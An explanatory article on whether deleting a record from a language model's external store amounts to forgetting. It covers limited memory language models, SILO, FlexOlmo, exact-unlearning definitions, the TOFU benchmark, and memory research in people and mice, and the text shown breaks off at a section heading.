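# Does deleting a fact from a language model's external store make the model forget it?

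## How a language model can keep its facts in a separate store

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a short word or part of a longer one. An ordinary model stores what it has learned from its training text in its weights (also called parameters), the numbers that training sets. Even a small model has hundreds of millions of weights, and no single one holds Napoleon's date of birth. Grammar and facts share the same weights, so it is hard to correct or remove one fact without disturbing something else.

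Some systems keep facts outside the weights in an external store, such as a database, document collection or memory file, which the model reads while answering and its operator can edit without retraining. A record is a single entry in the store that can be deleted. In *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2026) describe such a model, built at Cornell University, and argue that deleting a fact's record is enough to make the model forget it. Whether they are right depends largely on how the system finds a record, what happens when it finds none, and what the model stored in its weights during training.

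People may want a fact deleted because it is personal, because it comes from text whose publisher objects to its use, or, often, because it is wrong or out of date. In an ordinary model, deleting it means changing the weights, and Zhao and colleagues note that existing methods often damage the model's general ability or erase related knowledge along with the target. In *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, an independent audit of the Cornell model, Raeesi and Roed (2026) also give privacy and data governance as reasons to care whether deletion works.

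### A small store and a large one

Here is an example store about an invented violin maker, Maud Karsten. Each record is a triplet, a fact written as subject, relation and object.

| Record | Subject | Relation | Object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Maud Karsten | Birthplace | Aldermouth |
| 2 | M. Karsten | Born In | Aldermouth |
| 3 | Maud Karsten | Birth Hospital | Fenwick Infirmary |
| 4 | Fenwick Infirmary | Location | Aldermouth |
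| 5 | Maud Karsten | Home Town | Tarrow |
| 6 | Maud Karsten | Occupation | Violin maker |

The Cornell store has the same form and holds 54.6 million triplets, all taken from Wikipedia, with 9.5 million different subjects and 8.5 million different relations. A tidy database would need only a few thousand relations, so most of these relation labels must be close to free text. The same fact can plausibly be stored under more than one wording, as it is in records 1 and 2.

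### Search by similarity

With labels that loose, an exact search would fail constantly. A search for Karsten's "Place of Birth" would find nothing, because no record uses those words. Zhao and colleagues instead use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts, computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Their embedding model is small and public, and it produces lists of 384 numbers, according to its Hugging Face model card, *all-MiniLM-L6-v2*.

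To search, the software embeds every entry in advance, embeds the query when it arrives, and looks for the entries closest to it. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For a query embedding $q$ and a stored embedding $k$ it is

$$\cos(q,k)=\frac{q\cdot k}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert k\rVert}$$

which runs from −1 to 1 and reaches 1 when the two lists point in exactly the same direction. Sentence Transformers' *Semantic Search*, a guide to the software library that runs this embedding model, explains that such a search copes with synonyms, abbreviations and misspellings, where a keyword search needs matching words. The guide also mentions a cost of scale. Comparing a query with millions of embeddings one by one is slow, so large systems often use approximate indexes, which are much faster and sometimes miss a close match.

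### One lookup, step by step

The Cornell system is a limited memory language model (LMLM), which is pre-trained to look facts up in a store and is not graded on reproducing them from its weights. Four special tokens in its vocabulary mark the parts of a lookup. Suppose the model uses the store above, and a user gives it the opening words "Maud Karsten was born in".

1. The model emits the token that opens a lookup. It does so because its training text had lookups at points like this one. The software also adds a small fixed bonus to the scores of the lookup tokens, so that they appear reliably.
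2. It writes an entity, "Maud Karsten", then a separator token, then a relation, "Place of Birth", and then the token that calls for a value.
3. Writing pauses. Software outside the model embeds the pair "Maud Karsten, Place of Birth" and compares it with the keys of the store, meaning the subject and relation of each record.
4. Record 1 comes out closest, with a similarity of, say, 0.9. The released system accepts a match from 0.6 upwards, so the software pastes the object of that record, "Aldermouth", into the text and adds the closing token.
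5. The model resumes writing with "Aldermouth" now in front of it, and the natural next word is "Aldermouth". A later step can strip the lookup out, leaving an ordinary sentence.

The 0.9 is made up, but the 0.6 is the real setting. A score above 0.6 means only that two short texts lie close together. In the small store, record 2 would probably also score above 0.6 for this query, and records 3 and 5 might. The software picks record 1 because it takes only the best match.

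The software determines what happens when no record reaches 0.6, and experiments have handled this differently. When Zhao and colleagues had the model write biographies, a failed search returned the word "unknown" and the model continued from there, although its training had not included this case. In their sentence-completion test, the model continued from its weights after a failed search, without any lookup. In Raeesi and Roed's audit, the software searched again with the threshold at −1, which every record passes, and returned the nearest record whatever its score. Deleting record 1 could therefore lead to three different kinds of behaviour from the same model and store, depending on how the software handles a failed search.

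The model also doesn't always use the value pasted into its text. *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2025), the earlier version of the Cornell paper, prints a biography of the footballer Ko Itakura with all its lookups visible. The text mostly follows the store. For example, the lookup for a birth date returns "January 27, 1997" and the model writes "27th January 1997". But a lookup for the year Itakura joined a club returns the name of the club, and the model writes "2013". Another lookup, for the competition in which he made a debut, returns "Uruguay", apparently from a record about the opponent, and the model writes "2019 Copa América". The model may have guessed these answers from the surrounding text or drawn them from its weights, and one sample isn't enough to tell which.

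In a stricter design, the software restricts the model to queries that match the store's entries word for word. Zhao and colleagues tried this and found that it made the biographies worse. With their largest model, a trusted source supported 23.5% of the statements when queries were strict and 31.9% when the software used similarity search. They therefore kept similarity search as the default, so a query can still retrieve a record similar to the intended one.

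### Training a model not to memorise

The design described so far would not stop a model from memorizing the facts. The training recipe is meant to discourage that, starting with the training text. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o, a large commercial model, mark the facts in a small set of passages. A second model removed the worst markings, such as those that were badly formed or that the context did not support. They trained a third, smaller model on the rest and used it to mark the facts in the whole corpus, about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. Each marked fact became a triplet in the store and a lookup in the sentence, so this one pass produced both the store and the training text.

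A marked sentence about Karsten would read, "Maud Karsten was born in [Maud Karsten, Birthplace → Aldermouth] Aldermouth." The place name appears twice, once as the value the lookup returns and once as part of the original sentence.

Ordinary training shows the model a text and grades it on every token. The grade is a penalty called the loss. If the model gave the correct next token a probability $p$, the penalty is $-\log p$: about 0.7 for a probability of one half, and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. Training then nudges the weights so that the total goes down, and a text that keeps repeating a fact rewards weights that can reproduce it. An LMLM leaves some tokens out of the total. Write $x_t$ for the token at position $t$, $x_{<t}$ for everything before it, and $\theta$ for the weights. Then

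$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t \in U} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $U$ is the set of unmasked positions, which is every position except those of the returned values and of the token that closes a lookup. The model still earns a penalty for failing to open a lookup, or for asking the wrong question. It earns none for failing to predict the first "Aldermouth", so training puts no direct pressure on the weights to store it.

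The second "Aldermouth" does count toward the loss, but the answer already appears a few tokens earlier, and copying it is far easier than recalling it. The model therefore probably memorises little, though this isn't guaranteed. A more obvious gap is that the third model can miss a fact when marking the text. The fact then stays in the training text as ordinary words, which count toward the loss like any others.

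*Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a newer design from the same group, closes one of these gaps. It brackets each fact where it stands in the sentence without repeating it, so each marked fact occurs once and is masked there. The loss is still a sum over all tokens outside the brackets. To look up a fact, the software searches with the list of numbers the model computes internally at the lookup token, rather than with a query written in words. This lets the store hold any short stretch of text, whereas the older one could hold only triplets. The version built from Wikipedia has about 240 million entries. An auditor can still read the values and trace each one to its source document, but can no longer read the query that retrieved it.

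### Three arrangements, and what the weights hold in each

The most common way to attach a store to a model is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A search finds documents related to the user's question, the software places them before the question, and the model reads both before it answers. Zhao and colleagues used the four best-matching passages from Wikipedia in their comparison. The model is an ordinary one that keeps its factual knowledge in its parameters, or weights, as Feldman and colleagues note in their own comparison. The weights are therefore likely to hold much of what a public document collection contains, and the model typically relies on them when the search finds nothing. But they should hold nothing from a company's internal files if the model never trained on those files.

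An LMLM has a store of the same general kind, but the separation begins in pre-training. Its weights are meant to hold the language itself and what Zhao and colleagues call common knowledge. In their example, a sentence about Napoleon's birth, it is common knowledge that he had a mother and was born somewhere on some date, so that can stay in the weights. The date, the town and his mother's name are specific and belong in the store. Triplets suit short facts about people, places and things but not explanations or stories, so knowledge of those kinds remains in the model. Zhao and colleagues say that some factual knowledge also remains there, and how much of it concerns deleted facts has to be measured.

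Many people will encounter a third kind of external store, the notes that an assistant saves about its user. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* describes two settings in ChatGPT. Saved memories are details that the user has asked it to keep, such as a name or a dietary preference. Chat history lets it draw on earlier conversations, so someone who once mentioned liking Thai food may get a Thai suggestion when asking about lunch. Files and connected apps can hold the same information, and OpenAI treats each as a separate source, so the "store" is really several stores. The underlying model's weights hold many public facts but probably nothing about a private user's taste in lunch, since that detail arose after training and is kept in the notes. The main exception is later training. According to OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT FAQs*, the company may use chats and saved memories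 to improve its models if the user has left the relevant setting on. A detail used this way could end up in the weights of a later model, and deleting the note would not remove it from them.

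## What forgetting could mean for such a system

Suppose Maud Karsten asks the operator of the small store to make the system forget where she was born. The operator could interpret the request in at least four ways.

1. The system no longer gives the answer when someone asks for her birthplace.
2. No route leads to the fact, so no rewording and no chain of questions gets it out of the running system.
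3. No copy of the fact remains in anything the operator keeps, including the store, the backups and the weights.
4. The system is as it would be had it never held the record.

A system can meet one of these criteria and fail another. For simplicity, the examples assume that the weights never stored Karsten's birthplace, which someone would have to check with a real model.

### The four criteria and the small store

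The easiest way to meet the first criterion is to leave the store unchanged and add a filter that blocks the word "Aldermouth" in any answer about Karsten. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, call this behavioural suppression and distinguish it from deletion, because the information is still there and someone may recover it. For example, a request to spell the town's name backwards might get past the filter.

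Deleting records 1 and 2 does more. A search for Karsten's place of birth might now return record 5, and the system would answer that she was born in Tarrow, her home town. That answer is false, but it isn't "Aldermouth", so the system meets the first criterion. But a user could ask which hospital she was born in and get Fenwick Infirmary from record 3, then ask where the infirmary is and get Aldermouth from record 4, so the system fails the second criterion. It may still meet the third. If there are no backups, nothing left states her birthplace, since record 3 names only a hospital and record 4 isn't about her. The criteria are therefore not neatly ordered from weak to strong.

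In its 2014 Google Spain ruling, the Court of Justice of the European Union applied something close to the first criterion. In 1998 the newspaper La Vanguardia had printed two notices about an auction of property to recover Mario Costeja González's social security debts. More than a decade later, a Google search for his name still led to them. The court ruled that a search engine may have to remove such links from the results for a person's name, even if the page itself is lawful and stays online. The notices stayed in the newspaper's archive, where a search for other words could still find them. The court was worried that anyone could assemble a profile of a person by searching for their name. Removing the links helps prevent that, but it does much less to make the fact disappear, since the judgment itself recounts the debts.

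Suppose the operator moves records 1, 2 and 3 into an archive file that the search software never reads. No question retrieves them, so the system meets the second criterion. It fails the third, because the operator or anyone who steals the disk can still open the file. Some databases "delete" a record in much the same way, by marking it so that queries skip it while its data stays on disk.

Finally, suppose the operator destroys those three records and all their backups, but nobody updates the software's tally of how many records mention each town. Aldermouth's tally is still 3, although only record 4 now mentions the town. The tally doesn't contain Karsten's birthplace or lead anyone to her, so the system meets the first three criteria. But the tally would be 1 if the system had never held the deleted records. If the software uses the tally to decide which town to suggest first, those records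 still affect what users see.

Which criterion matters depends on why someone wants the deletion. When a fact is out of date, it may be enough that the system stops repeating it. When it's the address of someone hiding from a stalker, letting users work it out indirectly is as bad as stating it. A publisher may object to the system keeping a copy of its text even if no user can ever retrieve it.

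### Available and accessible memories

Psychologists call a memory available if it is still in storage, and accessible if the person can retrieve it under current conditions. Tulving and Pearlstone (1966), in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, tested whether people who can't recall a word have lost it or just can't retrieve it.

They played recorded word lists to high-school students in the Toronto area and analysed the results of 929 of them. A list had 12, 24 or 48 words, with one, two or four words in each category, and the recording named each category before its words, for example "weapons" before "bomb" and "cannon". The students knew they had to remember only the words, and nobody had told them there would be two kinds of test. Afterwards, half of each class got answer booklets with blank lines, and the other half got booklets that also listed the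 category names. Both halves had heard the same thing in the same room until then, so any difference in recall had to come from the test.

Students who saw the category names recalled more words on all nine lists, although the difference on the easiest list was too small to be reliable. The gap was largest for the list of 48 words in 48 categories, where students with the names recalled about 35 words and students without them about 16. When the students without the names were then shown them, they recalled more words than before on every list but the easiest, though never as many as the students who had seen the names from the start.

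Some of this could be guessing, since a student who reads "weapons" may write "cannon" without remembering it. Tulving and Pearlstone checked this on the list with the smallest reliable gap. Students given the category names wrote 3.1 more words on that list, including wrong ones, and 1.7 more correct words. The researchers estimated that lucky guesses would have added only about 0.16 correct words. The names helped students reach a category but made no difference to how many of its words they then recalled. Tulving and Pearlstone concluded that one can't infer what is in a person's memory from what the person recalls, though they allowed that some of the words might really have been lost.

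In the small store, the query is the retrieval cue, as the category name was in Tulving and Pearlstone's experiment. A tester who asks for Karsten's place of birth ten thousand times has tried only one cue. The operator can open the store and read every record, which no one can do with a student's memory. This makes it easy to check what is available in the store, but checking what is accessible is harder, because that depends on every query the model might write and every way the records might combine. A tester has to infer what the weights hold from the model's answers, as Tulving and Pearlstone did with their students.

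Neuroscientists have tried to reach a lost memory more directly. Ryan, Roy and colleagues (2015), in *Engram cells retain memory under retrograde amnesia*, trained mice to fear a chamber and labelled the brain cells active during the training so that light could later switch them on. Right after the training, they injected anisomycin, a drug that blocks the protein production lasting memories normally need. According to *Synaptic Ensemble Underlying the Selection and Consolidation of Neuronal Circuits during Learning*, the dose was moderate, enough to cause amnesia without stopping the cells from taking the label. The mice later behaved as if they had forgotten, but shining light on the labelled cells brought the memory back. Susumu Tonegawa, who directed the research, concluded in Healthcare in Europe's *Retrograde amnesia* (2015) that such memories "may not be erased, but could simply be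 lost and inaccessible for recall". Gisquet-Verrier and Riccio (2016), in *Rehebbilitating Memory*, agree that the problem is retrieval but dispute Ryan and Tonegawa's explanation.

A newer experiment found a limit to this. In *Comprehensive protein synthesis inhibition impairs natural and artificial memory recall*, Kim, Hong and Kaang (2026) gave some mice anisomycin alone and others anisomycin with a second drug, to block protein synthesis more fully. Back in the chamber where they had received shocks, both groups froze less than untreated mice and seemed to have forgotten. In a new chamber, light on the labelled cells made the first group freeze but had no significant effect on the second. The groups had only eight and seven mice, and Kim and colleagues didn't investigate the mechanism, but they suspect that the fuller blockade stopped the connections between the labelled cells from forming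 properly. If so, the ordinary test gave similar results for mice that couldn't reach a stored memory and mice that had never properly stored it.

Light can also bring back a memory that was lost without any drug. *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development* describes mice that learned to fear a chamber at 17 days old and then forgot it, as young mice normally do. At 63 days, shining light on the cells labelled in infancy made the mice freeze. The light didn't have this effect on mice that had visited the same chamber in infancy without any shocks. Without that second group, the light itself might have explained the fear. A test of forgetting in a language model needs a similar comparison with a system that never received the fact.

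### Otto's notebook

A mouse's brain cells are clearly part of the mouse, but it is less clear whether an external store is part of whatever does the remembering. Philosophers have argued about a very similar case for decades.

In a 1998 thought experiment, Andy Clark and David Chalmers described Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes what he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere. Otto hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, looks up the address in his notebook and goes to 53rd Street. Inga, whose memory is healthy, recalls the address and goes too. Most people would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers say the same of Otto, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. They point to four features: Otto consults the notebook constantly, he can easily get at its contents, he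 trusts what he finds, and the entry is there because he once accepted it. They are unsure whether the fourth is necessary for belief.

On this view, tearing out the page removes one of Otto's beliefs, much as a brain injury might remove one of Inga's. The case is harder if the page slips out and ends up under the sofa. Clark and Chalmers allow for short interruptions, since Otto doesn't stop believing things while he showers. But the entry has to be there when he needs it, so if nobody finds the page, Otto has presumably lost the belief even though the copy survives. That would be forgetting by the second criterion but not the third.

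Adams and Aizawa (2001), in *The bounds of cognition*, deny that the page was ever a memory. Written words get their meaning only from agreement among people, whereas thoughts, they argue, have meaning without it. Otto also has to pick up the notebook, find the page and read it, and Inga doesn't. Using the notebook constantly doesn't make it part of his mind. A thermostat controls the heating of a whole room, but the expansion of its metal strip still happens only in the strip. On this view, Otto has lost a tool but hasn't forgotten the address, because he never remembered it.

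Their point about meaning is hard to apply to a language model, because one could equally ask whether the numbers in its weights mean anything without human convention. Their point about process applies more easily, because a limited memory language model has to write a query and wait for other software to paste in the value.

Rupert (2004) argues in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* that if constant use, easy access and trust were enough for belief, anyone who can call directory assistance would already have beliefs about every listed person's number, which is absurd. Clark and Chalmers can avoid this by insisting on the fourth feature, that Otto once consciously accepted the entry. But then what Otto believes depends on something inside his head, and it is simpler to say that he uses the notebook as a tool. On Rupert's view, too, Otto loses part of a tool rather than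 a belief when he loses a page.

This objection has some force against the Cornell store. A separate model extracted the triplets, so the language model never accepted any of them, and in that respect the store is more like the directory than the notebook. The notes that ChatGPT saves about a user are closer to Otto's, since they come from its own conversations. But the Cornell model learned to write using lookups, and it depends on them much more than most people depend on directory assistance.

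Michaelian (2012), in *Is external memory memory?*, argues that human memory fits most of Clark and Chalmers's features badly. People store things they never believed, rebuild memories each time they recall them, and reject some of what comes to mind. They permanently lose rather little. Forgetting mostly makes memories inaccessible, especially those a person hasn't used often or recently, which usefully keeps each cue from bringing up far too much. A notebook, by contrast, keeps separate entries exactly as someone wrote them. Michaelian concludes that external memory isn't memory, roughly as fool's gold isn't gold, though the notebook may still be part of Otto's mind.

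Losing a page of the notebook differs from forgetting because it removes one entry completely and leaves the others untouched, which human forgetting seldom does. Michaelian contrasts the notebook with neural-network models of memory, in which stored items share one set of weights and can blend and interfere with one another. An ordinary language model is such a network, so its weights are closer to human memory in this respect, while an external store is closer to the notebook. If Michaelian is right, an operator who destroys a record removes it more thoroughly than what people usually call forgetting would.

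Loader (2013), in *Is my memory an extended notebook?*, objects that the Otto story already treats memory as something stored, and suggests thinking of remembering as something a person does. On that approach, the lost page would matter mainly because of what Otto can no longer do without it.

Whether deletion makes a model forget therefore depends on what "the model" includes. If it means the weights alone, then a limited memory language model that trained as intended never knew Karsten's birthplace, and deleting record 1 can't make it forget. If it means the weights and the store together, as Clark and Chalmers's view would support, deletion can make it forget, but records 2, 3 and 4 are part of the same memory, so deleting record 1 alone may not be enough.

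This choice has practical consequences for a method presented at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. In *Knowledge Externalization*, Li, You and colleagues (2026) take models that handle both images and text, and move knowledge of a chosen concept out of the weights and into a "memory token" kept outside the model. They report that the base model then forgets the concept, that the token restores it with high fidelity, and that an operator can edit the token or combine it with others. They see reversibility as an advantage because they think privacy rules call for removal that people can audit and undo. The base model alone no longer gives the answer, but anyone who also has the token can restore the knowledge whenever they like.

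Restoration alone doesn't show where the knowledge was in the meantime. The token may contain it, as a notebook page would, or the token may work partly like one of Tulving and Pearlstone's category names, as a cue for something the weights still hold. Editing the token changes what comes back, which suggests that it carries at least some content. Giving the token to a similar model that had never learned the concept could help tell which explanation is right. If that model also showed the knowledge, the knowledge must have come from the token.

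### As if the system had never held the record

The fourth criterion has a formal version, called exact unlearning, which applies to training data. Let $D$ be the training data, $A$ the training procedure and $A(D)$ the weights that it produces. Someone wants a part of the data, $D_f$, removed, and an unlearning procedure $U$ changes the trained weights accordingly. Unlearning is exact if

$$\Pr\left[U(A(D),D_f)\in S\right]=\Pr\left[A(D\setminus D_f)\in S\right]$$

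for every set $S$ of possible weights. The right-hand side describes a retain-only model, which is a reference model trained without the information in question.

The definition uses probabilities because training is partly random. Training usually starts from random weights and takes the data in random order, so two runs on the same data give different models. Exact unlearning therefore requires a procedure to produce each possible model with the same probability as retraining would, rather than to match the weights from one particular retraining run. Suppose that retraining would produce model P half the time and model Q the other half. A procedure that always produces P is not exact, even though P is a valid retrained model. Xu and colleagues point out that matching a retrained model's answers on a fixed list of prompts is not enough either. Retraining from scratch meets the definition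 automatically, but it takes a lot of computation for a large model. Approximate versions of the definition require only that the procedure's distribution of models be close to that of retraining, under stated assumptions.

The definition can give absurd results when applied unchanged to an external store. Suppose an assistant saved a note about a user's taste in lunch after its training had ended. The note was never in $D$, so retraining without it gives the same distribution as before. Doing nothing therefore counts as exact unlearning, even though the assistant can still quote the note.

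The Cornell system has a different problem, because its store and its training text come from the same articles. If those articles had never included a sentence about Karsten, the weights would probably be slightly different too, despite the masking. So the comparison has to cover the weights and the store together.

Stores also change over time, as users add records and software derives new ones from old. For a system like this, Xu and colleagues suggest a reference built by replaying its history without the event in question, with the other inputs held fixed where feasible. Write $h$ for the full history, $e$ for the event to leave out, and $R$ for the process that turns a history into weights and a store. If $\theta_u$ and $M_u$ are the weights and the store after the deletion, the adapted criterion is

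$$(\theta_u,M_u)\overset{d}{=}R(h\setminus e)$$

where the sign in the middle means that both sides have the same distribution.

The replay has a clear result for the stale tally, because software that never saw the three destroyed records would have counted 1. Users' actions are harder to replay. Suppose a user learned from record 1 that Karsten came from Aldermouth, and then added a record that the town is known for its violin makers. If the other inputs stay fixed, the reference system contains the added record, even though the user might never have written it without record 1. Xu and colleagues therefore want testers to specify which events they can replay and how they will compare the resulting histories.

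The choice of $e$ matters even more. If $e$ is only the arrival of record 1, the reference system still holds record 2 and still answers "Aldermouth". An operator who deletes only record 1 then meets the fourth criterion exactly but fails the first. Similarly, a model retrained without one newspaper article can still learn the story from a hundred others.

If Karsten wants the fact itself gone, $e$ has to cover every form the fact arrived in, including record 2 and the link through the hospital. The system should then be compared with a never-exposed control, a matched system that never received the fact. The control might still sometimes answer "Aldermouth", for instance if many of the other violin makers in its store come from there. If, after the deletion, the tested system gives that answer no more often than the control does, its correct answers are no evidence that it still holds the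 fact.

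## The case that deleting the record is forgetting

The case for deletion depends on the fact having only ever been in the store. Suppose this is true of Karsten's birthplace, and that only records 1, 2 and 3 reveal it. The operator can delete them in a moment, without any training. The birthplace was never in the weights, so it doesn't have to be removed from them. The other records are unchanged, so the system can still answer that Karsten made violins.

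Zhao and colleagues argue that with their design, "forgetting reduces to removing entries". Making an ordinary model forget is much messier, and they point out that existing methods struggle when the material to forget is as much as 5% of the training data.

If the condition holds, deletion also leaves the system as it would be had it never held the record. Let $\theta$ be the weights, $M$ the store, $r$ the record and $e$ the event that added it. Training never used $r$, so replaying the history $h$ without $e$ gives the same distribution of weights as before. As long as nothing else in the store derives from $r$, the replayed store lacks only that record:

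$$R(h\setminus e)\overset{d}{=}(\theta,\;M\setminus\{r\})$$

The right-hand side is what the operator has after the deletion. This follows from how the system works, so nobody needs to test it.

Designers have tried to keep facts out of a model's weights in two ways. Isolation excludes the data from the model's training altogether. Masking trains the model on the text but leaves the facts out of the loss, so the model isn't trained to predict them.

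### Isolation: weights that never saw the data

Worries about copyright led to an early example of isolation. In *SILO Language Models*, Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) trained a model with 1.3 billion weights only on public-domain or permissively licensed text. They put riskier text, such as copyrighted books, news and private emails, in a store that the model reads only when answering. They reasoned that training data is hard to trace or remove after training, so the model should be trained only on text that nobody is likely to withdraw.

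The store in their main version has an entry for every token of the stored text. The key is an embedding of the words that came before the token, and the value is the token itself. To predict what follows a passage $x$, the software finds the stored contexts most similar to $x$ and checks which token came next in each. This gives a second set of probabilities, which it mixes with the model's own:

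$$P(y\mid x)=\lambda\,P_{\text{LM}}(y\mid x)+(1-\lambda)\,P_{k\text{NN}}(y\mid x)$$

Here $y$ is a possible next token, $P_{\text{LM}}$ comes from the weights, $P_{k\text{NN}}$ comes from the store, and $\lambda$ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. If the operator removes a book, its entries leave $P_{k\text{NN}}$, and $P_{\text{LM}}$ never depended on the book, so Min and colleagues can say that removed data is "guaranteed not to contribute to any model predictions".

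They tested this on the seven Harry Potter novels, measuring how well the system predicted each novel's text when the store held the other six and when it held none of them. They used perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. Average perplexity was 12.9 with the other novels in the store, 16.5 without them, and 17.4 with no store, when the model relied on its weights alone. Removing the novels therefore eliminated most of the store's benefit, and the remainder presumably came from other books in the store. Because the novel being tested was never in the store, the experiment shows how much the other six helped, but not whether anyone could recover the text of a deleted book.

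Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, applied isolation to the weights themselves. Their model is a mixture of experts, in which a router picks a few of several sub-networks, called experts, to process each token. Each data owner takes a copy of a public model, freezes it, and trains one new expert alongside it on the owner's private data. The operator then combines the experts into one model. If an owner withdraws, the operator removes that owner's expert and its entry in the router. No other part of the model was trained on that owner's data, so Shi and colleagues say that removing the expert "guarantees complete removal of its associated data".

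The data here is trained into a removable part of the model's weights, which isn't strictly an external store. When Shi and colleagues removed the expert trained on news, the model got worse at writing news but stayed about as good at unrelated tasks.

An optional step weakens the guarantee slightly. After combining the experts, the operator can tune the router on public text that a classifier has picked for its resemblance to each owner's data. This adjusts all the router's entries together, so a faint trace of a withdrawn dataset could survive in the entries that remain. The trace would reflect what kind of text the owner had and is very unlikely to include any particular fact. Skipping the step avoids the problem and lowers the full model's average score on a set of benchmarks only from 52.4 to 51.3.

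Shi and colleagues also tested how much private text someone could extract while an expert was still in place. They took 10,000 documents from the mathematics data, gave the model the first 32 tokens of each, and generated ten continuations. A document counted as extracted if any continuation closely matched the original. The rate was 0.7% for the combined model with the mathematics expert, and 0.1% for a public model that had never seen the mathematics data. In the public model's matches, they found that the openings seemed to determine what came next. A rate of 0.1% after removing the expert would therefore not be evidence of a leak.

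### What the stronger guarantee covers, and what it costs

Isolation gives a stronger guarantee than masking because it doesn't depend on how well anyone tests the model. If the weights never processed a text during training, no prompt can extract it from them. With masking, the weights did process the text and may have retained some of it. Someone has to measure how much, and the measurement can miss things.

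But isolating a document from the weights doesn't necessarily isolate the facts in it. Suppose the store holds a newspaper article that gives Karsten's birthplace, and a court judgment in the public domain gives it too. The model may have learned the birthplace from the judgment during training, and deleting the article from the store won't remove it from the weights. This could easily happen with SILO, because legal text made up 27% of the training data for its main version and Min and colleagues did not filter out personal information. They guarantee only that the article no longer contributes, not that the system has forgotten the birthplace.

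Keeping data out of training also makes the model worse. Min and colleagues compared their model, SILO, with Pythia, a model of similar size trained mostly on riskier text. Across eight kinds of text that SILO's training data covered poorly or not at all, SILO's average perplexity without a store was 19.0, compared with 11.3 for Pythia. Adding a store lowered SILO's perplexity to 12.0, closing about 90% of the gap, but made the system considerably slower. A store also improves Pythia, so a developer who doesn't care about removal can still get better results by using Pythia with a store.

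A smaller version of FlexOlmo with four experts averaged 47.8 on a set of benchmarks. A model trained on all the same data together, with no restrictions, averaged 51.5 but needed about twice the computation. With the same computation as FlexOlmo and half the data, the unrestricted model averaged 46.3, slightly below FlexOlmo.

FlexOlmo also can't withdraw anything smaller than a whole dataset. If Karsten's birthplace is in one news article, the operator has to remove the entire news expert or have its owner retrain it without that article. SILO can delete a single passage, but only if its designers put that passage in the store. In both designs, someone has to decide before training which data might have to be removed later. That is hard to predict for individual facts, because somebody could want almost any fact about a living person deleted.

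### Masking: weights that saw the text

Masking avoids that decision by treating every specific fact as one that might need to be deleted. The limited memory language models of Zhao and colleagues and Feldman and colleagues train on the whole text of Wikipedia, so they learn its vocabulary and style, and how its subjects relate to one another. The designers hope to keep these benefits while letting an operator delete facts one at a time.

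The drawback is that the equation above no longer holds automatically, since even a masked sentence about Karsten can change the weights slightly. The change may have nothing to do with her birthplace, but the design alone doesn't prove that. The designers claim that after deletion, the system behaves like one that never had the facts. That claim has to be tested, and both teams tested it on a benchmark made for methods that edit weights.

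### Two hundred authors who don't exist

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, invented 200 authors and had GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each, based on details such as a birthplace, a birth year, a genre and the parents' occupations. A model can't have read about these authors in pre-training, so researchers control its only source of the facts. GPT-4's first attempt was easy to guess, with most of the authors born in the 1970s and book titles full of words like "echoes" and "whispers", so Maini and colleagues chose the details themselves and had GPT-4 write the questions and answers from them. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the de facto testbed for unlearning in language models.

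Both Cornell teams used the version in which a model has to forget 5% of the authors. It works like this:

1. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 4,000 questions and answers. Fine-tuning is further training of a model that has already gone through pre-training.
2. They fine-tune another copy on only the 3,800 questions about the 190 authors to be kept. This is the retain-only model.
3. They apply an unlearning method to the model that learned everything, to make it forget the other ten authors.
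4. They compare the result with the retain-only model on the 200 questions about those ten authors, and check that it still answers other questions well.

The comparison in the last step produces a number called forget quality. It starts from the truth ratio, which measures how plausible the model finds wrong answers compared with the right one. One question asks which genre Carmen Montenegro mainly writes in. The right answer, reworded so that the model can't score well just by having memorised a sentence, is that her "primary literary genre is Historical Fiction". A wrong answer has the same wording but says "Romance". There are five wrong answers for each question, and the truth ratio is

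$$R_{\text{truth}}=\frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}P(\hat a_i\mid q)^{1/|\hat a_i|}}{P(\tilde a\mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

where $q$ is the question, $\tilde a$ is the reworded right answer, the $\hat a_i$ are the wrong ones, and $|a|$ is the number of tokens in an answer. The exponents stop long answers from losing out just because they are long. A model that remembers Montenegro finds the right answer much more plausible, so its ratio is low. This can expose knowledge that the model doesn't state, for example when it has learned to reply "I don't know".

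A model that never heard of Montenegro won't necessarily have a ratio of exactly 1, since it may find historical fiction a likelier guess than romance. So the target is whatever the retain-only model produces. Each model gives 200 truth ratios, one for each question. Let $F_u(t)$ be the share of the unlearned model's ratios that are at most $t$, and $F_r(t)$ the same share for the retain-only model. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between the two curves:

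$$D=\sup_t\left|F_u(t)-F_r(t)\right|$$

The test then gives a p-value, called the forget quality, which is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. When Maini and colleagues compared a retain-only model with one that had learned everything, using the larger 10% version, they got about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹, so the test can clearly detect a model that has forgotten nothing.

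A broken model can also stop giving the right answers, so there is a second score, model utility. It combines three measures of answer quality on each of three sets of questions: about the authors the model should remember, about real authors, and about the world. The score is the harmonic mean of these nine numbers, which a single low number can reduce sharply. If eight of them are 0.8 and one is 0.05, the ordinary average is 0.72 but the harmonic mean is only 0.30.

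The four weight-editing methods that Maini and colleagues tried did badly. With only 1% of the authors to forget, none reached a forget quality of 0.05. With more to forget, some reached it, but by then they had damaged the model so badly that one answer about an author's future plans ended in "running running running".

### Deletion against NPO

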